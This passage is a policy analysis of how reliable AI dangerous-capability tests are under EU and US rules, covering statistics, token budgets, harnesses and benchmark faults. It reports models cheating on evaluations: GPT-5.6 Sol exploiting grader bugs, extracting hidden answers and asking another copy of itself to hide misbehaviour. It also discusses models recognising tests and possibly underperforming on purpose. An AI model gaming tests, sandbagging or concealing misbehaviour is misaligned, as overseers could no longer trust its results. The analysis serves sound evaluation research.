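AISI gives these results as counts, but the uncertainty is easy to work out. Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is then

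C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The exact 95% interval runs between two values of p. With 3 successes in 10, the lower end is about 7%, because a model with that success rate would have only a 2.5% chance of doing so well. The upper end is about 65%, because a model with that rate would have only a 2.5% chance of doing so badly.

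| Successes in 10 attempts | Measured rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Up to about 26% (one-sided 95% bound) |
| 3 | 30% | About 7–65% |
| 6 | 60% | About 26–88% |

The bound for zero successes comes from asking how high the true rate could be if ten failures in a row still had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a developer's framework set its cyber threshold at a 50% success rate on this attack (AISI sets no such threshold), neither a score of 3 in 10 nor a score of 6 in 10 would settle whether the model had reached it, because 50% is inside both intervals. A model with a true rate of 60% would score below 50% in about 17% of ten-attempt tests, and the developer would then wrongly leave out its safeguards. A model with a true rate of 40% would score 50% or more in about 37% of them.

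The improvement from April to May could also be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37 for 3 successes in 10 attempts against 6 in 10, so two equally capable models could easily have differed by this much. AISI had better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because that checkpoint completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

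More runs would help, but the precision comes slowly. To measure a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points either way, a tester needs about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 96 runs.

AISI let the model read and write up to 100 million tokens of text in each run, so 96 runs could take nearly 10 billion tokens. Evaluators could use fewer tokens by counting the steps completed, which gives more information per run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Failed attempts also count toward this average, but a developer would still have to judge how dangerous a model is if it gets two-thirds of the way through an attack.

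A model that fails all ten times appears to be below a 50% threshold, but that threshold may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If the model's true success rate were 10%, it would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and an attacker who then made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

### Why failing a test proves little

These intervals account only for chance, not for whether the testers gave the model a fair opportunity to show what it can do. Fairness matters much more when a model fails than when it succeeds. Taking over the simulated network without cheating shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the skill or may have run out of computing budget, refused the task, hit a software bug or had poor instructions.

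The strength of the evidence depends on how often the test would miss a model that has the ability. Call that miss rate m, and suppose for simplicity that a model without the ability always fails. If testers start out thinking it equally likely that the model has the ability or lacks it, then after a failure the probability that the model has it is

m / (1 + m)

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain capability, and the model then fails a test for it. If the test misses 5% of models that have the capability and never flags a model that lacks it, the chance that this model has it falls to about 5%, so the failure is good evidence that it doesn't. With a miss rate of 60%, the chance falls only to about 38%. With a miss rate of 100%, it stays at 50%, so the testers have learned nothing.

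A miss rate of 100% can occur in practice. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that capped each run at 10 million tokens could therefore have expected every run to fail, even with Mythos Preview. A thousand such runs would have produced a very narrow confidence interval around a success rate of zero and still missed the ability.

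Budgets affect less dramatic results too. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of shorter hacking problems required budgets of 10 million tokens or more. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its estimate of the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a cap that had little effect two years ago may now hide a large part of what a model can do.

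Testers have no obvious point at which they can safely stop increasing the computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind the two simulations, compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security laboratory Irregular, likewise concluded that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

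Extra computing doesn't raise scores on every kind of test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the scores of all the models AISI tried levelled off within their usual computing budgets. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. A low score on medical questions may therefore be better evidence of a real limit than a low score on hacking, which is one of the main risks the laws cover.

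A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the relevant capability. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, but a developer with a threshold for attacks on power stations might have drawn that conclusion from the score.

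In principle, Appendix 3.2 addresses the problem of low budgets by requiring testers to match the elicitation that real attackers could manage. But it doesn't specify a budget, and the right one changes. As tokens get cheaper, attackers can afford longer runs, so a test can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with this appendix. The practices it records include flexible token limits in hacking tests and, for chemical and biological tests, results from five attempts per task. Both are sensible, but neither shows whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

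AISI's remedy is to report a curve of scores at rising budgets instead of a single score. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it identifies by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as the budget grows. An AI Office official could ask a signatory for such a curve, since the Code requires signatories to explain their elicitation.

### Tests that are too easy

AISI's simulations can also overstate a model's abilities. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it can't say for sure whether the model could break into well-defended ones. If a developer's threshold concerns "hardened" targets, a 60% success rate in these simulations would be a false positive for some models and an accurate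 warning for others, and only a harder test could distinguish them.

Such tests are becoming scarce. In May, AISI's set of shorter problems contained only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, despite the low 2.5-million-token cap. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth every time. A score near 100% shows that a model has passed a low threshold, but not by how much. That matters to a developer with one set of safeguards for High and a stricter set for Critical.

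In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that scores on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were near the maximum, so they could hide a large gap in the ability to develop exploits. Confusion also arose because some people had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

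Under Appendix 2.2 of the Code, an easy test could excuse a provider from some of its duties. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on all the relevant light benchmarks. A far more capable model would meet that condition if both models scored 99%. To guard against this, the Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude those on which models already score near the maximum, and a margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. Both safeguards depend on the provider noticing that a test no longer distinguishes between models.

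### When the model cheats

METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the tests METR would grade it with. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

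The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. The last column compares each estimate with an invented threshold of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No, but the interval extends above it |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
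| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because the model didn't do the task, but it produces a false negative if the model could have completed the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can produce a false positive, since copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

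METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's usual method would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. If a developer quoted only the 11.3-hour figure in a transparency report, it would be citing a real result from a respected tester, but readers would not know how fragile that result was.

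METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because its own test had failed, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This method is sensible for a typical model but works worst for one that breaks from the trend, which is also the kind that a threshold is most needed to catch. In May, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trends for hacking.

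METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. A developer could therefore lower a model's measured score, even by accident, by writing instructions that lead the model to take shortcuts and then counting those shortcuts as failures. In tests of hacking ability, it isn't clear that cheating should count against a model, since a model that gets at a grader's hidden files has shown some of the skill being tested.

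### A laboratory trial with novices

Legislators worry most about an untrained person making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, and question sets and simulations don't closely resemble that situation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much closer test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

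Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

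Four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed before the results were known had predicted 27% and 12%. Many of them presumably knew how well chatbots did on biology questions, and Hong and colleagues conclude that such scores may overstate how much chatbots help novices in a laboratory. A developer that used a question set to test whether its model crossed a threshold for helping novices could therefore have got a false positive.

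The trial doesn't rule out that the chatbots helped, though. So few people finished that it was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. A trial with these completion rates would find a significant difference only about 36% of the time if the chatbots doubled the odds of success, and about 73% of the time if they tripled them.

Other results point to some benefit. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%), though the difference just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% to 62.5%). The chatbot group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

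Whether the trial clears a model depends on how the developer worded its threshold. A standard approximation from the counts puts the difference on the main outcome between 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better with a chatbot. That would be enough to rule out a 15-point increase, like the invented threshold in the section on California and New York. But the same data can't rule out a doubling of the success rate, which adds only a few points when hardly anyone succeeds without help. A developer whose threshold was "twice as likely to succeed" would therefore have to call the result inconclusive.

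Elicitation was a problem here too. The participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have been the best way to get advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the chatbots more didn't do better at growing cells, which is evidence against the idea that participants used them too little. Hong and colleagues warn that the trial may not be a good estimate of the worst case. A more practised or determined user might get more out of the same models.

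The trial's 39 sessions were held five days a week, so the laboratory work alone took nearly twice the Code's guideline of 20 business days. The paper appeared about six months later. By then, several developers had released newer models, to which the result may not apply. A provider that must finish its assessment before release will usually have to rely on faster and less realistic tests.

Developers could follow the trial's example and name their main outcome in advance, which takes little effort. Because Hong and colleagues did so, readers know that the significant result for growing cells was a secondary finding in a subgroup. If a developer named no outcome in advance, it could run many comparisons and report only the most convenient one, and readers couldn't tell. The American statutes don't require developers to register their outcomes, and the Code doesn't list registration among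 its examples of good practice.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test much as it would elsewhere. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that it does. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models and has run experiments on the subject with OpenAI. He reports that some models reasoned explicitly about what "the grader wants" and searched for files with names such as "grader.py". He puts the rate of test recognition at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. Because these are different models, the training may not explain the whole difference.

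Hobbhahn reports that recognising a test changes what a model does. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed this recognition and rarer when they induced it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave.

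Most thresholds in the laws and frameworks concern what a model can do, not how it tends to behave. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test hasn't necessarily hidden an ability. To hide one, it would have to recognise the test, have some reason to score low, and fail convincingly. The evidence from Apollo Research and OpenAI is mostly about whether models recognise tests. That is already a problem for a developer that relies on a model's good behaviour as a safeguard, because the model may behave worse outside tests.

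By a rough calculation, a model that could solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, but recognised 20.6% of them as tests and deliberately failed those, would score about 40%. A margin of about 10 points would cover the loss. But if the tasks it recognised were mostly the most obviously dangerous ones, the model might fail nearly all the tasks that mattered while its overall score hardly changed.

METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. Since OpenAI caught the model cheating and concealing its misbehaviour, METR thinks OpenAI would probably also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. There is evidence for that concern too, since in one type of incident that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another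 copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Testers can make it harder for a model to underperform. They can read its written reasoning for signs that it is doing so, and they can train it further on the task, which may bring out an ability it doesn't show when asked. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of the model without its guardrails. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not penalising the model for what it writes in its reasoning, since penalties could teach it to hide its intentions. Even so, METR says an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model is getting better at evading the developer's monitoring. An outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems to check.

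### How much error can a safety margin absorb?

The present system makes some allowance for inexact tests. The Code includes a safety margin because tests miss things, and a developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold when it can't rule that out. Both practices help, but much more with some errors than with others.

Safety margins deal best with chance, because a provider can calculate how large the margin should be. In the earlier example of a 50% threshold on AISI's network attack, a provider that wanted 95% confidence that its model was below the threshold would have to act on as few as 2 successes in 10 runs, because a model with a true rate of 50% would get 2 or fewer slightly more than 5% of the time. But a model with a true rate of only 20% would get at least 2 successes in about 62% of tests, and its provider would then have to apply unnecessary safeguards. With 100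 runs, the provider could wait for 42 successes before acting and would almost never restrict the weaker model. More runs reduce both kinds of error, while a wider margin reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Poor elicitation is harder to cover with a safety margin. A provider that tested with 2.5 million tokens per task might measure a time horizon of 2 hours and double it to 4 to be safe. AISI's results suggest that the figure with 50 million tokens could be 14 hours. The provider could only learn that it needed a sevenfold margin by running the larger test, and then it could use that result directly. The best substitute for the larger test is experience with earlier models. The Code tells providers to consider how accurate similar assessments have proved, so a provider could check how much its earlier models' scores rose in the year after release and widen its margin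 accordingly. That won't help if the newest models gain more from extra computing than the old ones did, as AISI found.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary too widely for any ordinary margin of error to cover. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and a provider that allowed for errors of that size would have to treat nearly every frontier model as over the threshold.

Precautionary classification has a different weakness, because a developer needs some reason to be cautious. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after the model had done well on all three of its hacking tests. A model that failed those tests because its budget was too small, or because it deliberately underperformed, would have given OpenAI no reason for caution. Precaution therefore helps when results are ambiguous, but not when they are clear and wrong. Developers can reduce this problem by assuming that each new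 model is at least as capable as the last, and requiring strong evidence before they treat it as less dangerous. As models reach the top scores on these tests, classification will increasingly depend on this assumption, and the test results will add little.

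## Can the results of different developers be compared?

The results that developers publish today mostly can't be compared. Two companies may test their models on different tasks, or on the same tasks with different tools, budgets and safeguards. This matters for duties that depend on how one model compares with another, but hardly matters for those that only hold a developer to its own promises.

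### Where the laws need comparisons

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so somebody has to compare a model with its rivals. Article 55, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The two parts of that requirement conflict, because a protocol becomes standard only after many testers have adopted it, and by then researchers may have found a better one. The Code gives more weight to the state of the art than to standardisation.

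Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* exempts a model from the security rules if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download. The two models will often come from different companies, but the Code doesn't include a test for comparing them. It also doesn't specify whether the model must be inferior in every respect. A model could be worse than a downloadable one at programming but better at virology, so a thief would still gain something by stealing it. Given the purpose of the commitment, a provider should probably compare dangerous capabilities one by one.

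In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature says that not all developers report consistently, and calls for mandatory reporting that is "standardized, and objective". The operative sections require much less. A large developer must summarise its assessments and their results, but it chooses the tests, units and layout. Section 22757.12(c)(4) encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Two transparency reports can therefore both comply without sharing a single measurement. New York's RAISE Act does not standardise results either, although DIGIT could try to do so with a rule on reporting.

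### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider skip some duties if its new model is no riskier than an older "safe reference model". The rule applies to each risk separately, so a model can qualify for cyber offence but not for biology.

The provider can use an older model as the reference model if it has completed a full assessment of that model, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 also qualifies, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. In both cases, the provider must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and it must know the model well. Providers are presumed to know their own models well enough. To use another company's model, the provider needs everything a full assessment would require, including the parameters,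 which rules out most competitors' products.

The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- On relevant, state-of-the-art light benchmarks, its scores are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
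- The provider knows of no difference in architecture, tools, safeguards or other characteristics that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The rule will probably be most useful for smaller, cheaper versions of a flagship model that the provider has already assessed.

Without some margin for error, almost no model could meet the condition on scores. If a provider tested the same model twice on ten benchmarks, the second score on each benchmark would be higher than the first about half the time, so the chance that none of the second scores was higher would be about 1 in 1,000.

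Statistical error is a poor guide to how large the margin should be. If the reference model scores 60% on a benchmark of 500 questions, a second model would have to score about 6 points higher before the provider could be reasonably sure that it was better. With 100 questions, it would have to score nearly 14 points higher. A provider that disregarded every difference within the statistical error would therefore find it easier to qualify for the exemption with a small, imprecise benchmark. To prevent this, the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. The sensible reading is that uncertainty should count against the exemption, so a provider with an imprecise test would need the new model to score clearly below the old one.

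If a model qualifies, the provider no longer has to:

- have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk (Appendix 3.5)
- give such evaluators free access to the model after release for the same purpose (Measure 3.5)
- update the Model Report every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every risk identified (Measure 7.6)
- publish a summary of the Model Report, or of the framework if all the provider's models qualify (Measure 10.2).

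The provider still has to assess the model and justify its use of the exemption in a Model Report to the AI Office. But most of these exemptions exclude the people who might notice that the comparison was wrong. If outside evaluators don't test the model and the public gets no summary, only the AI Office can check the provider's reasoning.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if somebody finds a jailbreak that makes its risks unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference model or fulfil all the duties it skipped. It may have to act sooner, because an incident with a "similar model" can oblige a provider to update its report, and reference models count as similar under the Code's glossary.

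A provider could also raise the reference level gradually. If model B scores one point higher than model A, the provider might treat the gain as minor and later use B as the reference for model C. After ten such steps, the score would be ten points higher, although no single comparison had shown a material increase. Appendix 2 doesn't clearly forbid this. If outside evaluators didn't test B, the AI Office could object that B never completed a full assessment.

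### What makes scores differ

Developers often write their own tests. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 published software flaws a model can find again. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, but that test also requires a model to exploit the flaws, so the two scores can't be used to judge which model is better at hacking.

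A developer can describe the difference between two models' results on a single test in several ways. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of the flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 8.3 percentage points more, which is a relative increase of 10.2%, and missed 44% fewer flaws. All three descriptions are correct, so a standard format would have to specify one or require the underlying numbers.

Opus 5.5 got its score with safeguards disabled, which is the right way to measure what a model can do. An outsider who tests a commercial product usually can't disable them. Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards. According to Help Net Security, when Fable blocks a request to write an exploit, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An outsider who ran a hacking test on Fable could therefore be scoring Opus 4.8 on many of the tasks.

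Comparisons also depend on which version of a model was tested. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing an early version can help in judging the risk of internal use, but comparing METR's findings with another developer's results for a finished product would mean comparing models at different stages of development.

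The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a set, and the developer gives it five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The expected score is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

A competitor's model with a 50% chance of solving each task would score about 50% if it got only one attempt at each, so the weaker model would appear far ahead.

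### Two scores for one model on one day

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that measures progress towards general AI, published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The benchmark measures general ability, not danger, and no law refers to it. But ARC Prize changed the set-up while keeping the model and the games the same, so the results show how much the set-up can affect a score.

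Testers connect a model to a task through a harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here with costs rounded.

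| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Reasoning effort changed the score a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The adapter runs were also cheaper, so the higher scores didn't come from a bigger budget.

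OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out each game again. When Bigio and Sanders retained the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

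TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on a different harness, the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is about eight times Sol's score, not the thirteen times implied by the outlets' comparison.

Bigio and Sanders recommend comparing models in the set-up their customers use. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparisons between companies because it treats them alike. Each set-up suits a different purpose. The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison, but a developer that used it to decide whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold could badly underestimate what the model can do. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, the tools that testers must match would include the developer's own features, so tests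 that comply will use a different set-up for each company's models, and their scores will be harder to compare.

The practical solution is to report both, as ARC Prize now does. The Code's signatories already have to tell the AI Office how their scores compare across "evaluation settings". Appendix 2 requires proper evaluations for the "similarly safe or safer" comparison but doesn't expressly require the same set-up for both models. With results like these, a provider could make a much stronger new model look weaker than its old one by testing the old model with the better harness and the new one with the basic harness. The duty to elicit both models fully should prevent this, if the AI Office notices the difference in harnesses.

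Comparisons with human performance also depend on which baseline a developer uses. ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, while Bigio and Sanders estimate from its records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be right because the scoring rewards players for using few moves and not every tester solved every game. But a developer whose model scored 38% could describe it as far below human ability or as only ten points behind the average person. ARC Prize also recruited its roughly 500 testers from the general public, whereas a law or framework concerned with expert-level hacking would need results from expert hackers.

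### When everyone uses the same faulty test

Developers could avoid many of these problems by running the same test in the same way, but only if the test is sound. In 2026, OpenAI found serious faults in two tests that developers widely used to compare programming ability. Neither test measures danger directly, but OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming as part of its Preparedness Framework.

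SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. The model must fix a bug without seeing the automated tests used to judge its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features outside the task.

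That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Small differences between leading models near that limit could come more from how they guessed the hidden requirements than from their programming skill.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out what they had memorized of the problems. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which suggests that the material had been in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks added 6.2 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the best score had improved over the preceding six months.

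OpenAI therefore recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed some broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy, because their checks accept incomplete solutions.

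Others found faults independently. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Its figure is lower than OpenAI's at least partly because it excludes tasks that are too easy. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

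Faults like these could distort a comparison under Appendix 2. If the reference model was trained on the test answers and the new model wasn't, the new model could score lower despite being more capable, and the provider would then qualify for lighter duties.

### Two system cards on biological risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November 2026, and both companies' system cards cover the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the card. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its CB-2 threshold. High concerns help with known threats, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons, so these results don't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous. OpenAI's Critical threshold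 is closer to CB-2, and OpenAI did not place either model at that level for biology.

The developers also report different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-science model, lists the company's biology tests. They include questions on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting tasks, multiple-choice virology questions and predictions of how proteins and viruses behave. Anthropic's card reports an exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 and graders judged the results.

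| | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models | Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | High reached | CB-2 not reached |
| Change from earlier models | Slightly worse on tests for High, slightly better on tests for Critical | Graders thought the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, against 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5 |
| Signs of limited ability | None declared at Critical level | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

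In Anthropic's exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. This suggests that the model saved a lot of time, though it rests on the participants' own estimates. The low feasibility scores suggest that the model helped less, and Anthropic found that it overestimated how novel its ideas were. OpenAI's test scores are easier to reproduce, but the tests are less like the work of a team trying to make a weapon. Because 15 working days can't be converted into a percentage of virology questions, the cards don't show which company's model gives more help.

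thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, another developer couldn't apply Anthropic's threshold to its own results, even if it repeated the exercise exactly.

The companies differ again on AI research. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its corresponding autonomy threshold. thezvi disputes this because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it doesn't settle whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, although thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability. Someone who read only the two classifications might conclude that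 OpenAI's model was the better researcher, but neither card shows this.

### Reporting and testing standards

A common standard could cover how developers describe their tests, how they run them, or which score should trigger action. These three options need very different amounts of agreement.

The Code comes closest to a reporting standard. Its Measure 7.3 requires developers to describe their tests, including how scores vary between model versions, so an AI Office official with two Model Reports could find out why their scores differ. Outside researchers can't do this from the public system cards alone. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of elicitation practices at eight developers is useful but limited to what the companies chose to disclose.

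Shared software for running tests already exists. Vanschoren describes Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that works with models from many companies, and a similar open-source tool from the research group EleutherAI. MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers AILuminate, which tests how models respond to dangerous requests in 12 areas, including chemical and biological weapons. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Vanschoren still regards safety benchmarks as immature. Many contain AI-written questions, which can make them unreliable.

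One organisation can also run the same tests on every developer's models. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, some covering chemical and biological risks. One measures how often a model games a task instead of doing it, and the company found rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan funds the tracker itself and publishes the underlying results. Using the same tests removes many differences in method, but it doesn't ensure that the results reflect each model's full ability, especially if the company has to test a version with safeguards.

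The laws allow for official standards. A European harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of compliance, which the Code doesn't. Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. When identifying risks, they must take account of information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of national testing bodies, if the AI Office endorses the network for this purpose. This duty doesn't make any joint test compulsory.

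In California, a large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards. A national standard could come from NIST, the federal standards agency, and an international one from a body such as ISO. This duty gives even voluntary standards some legal weight, because a developer that promised to follow one would have to keep that promise. But a developer could instead explain that it prefers its own method.

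### The case against standardising early

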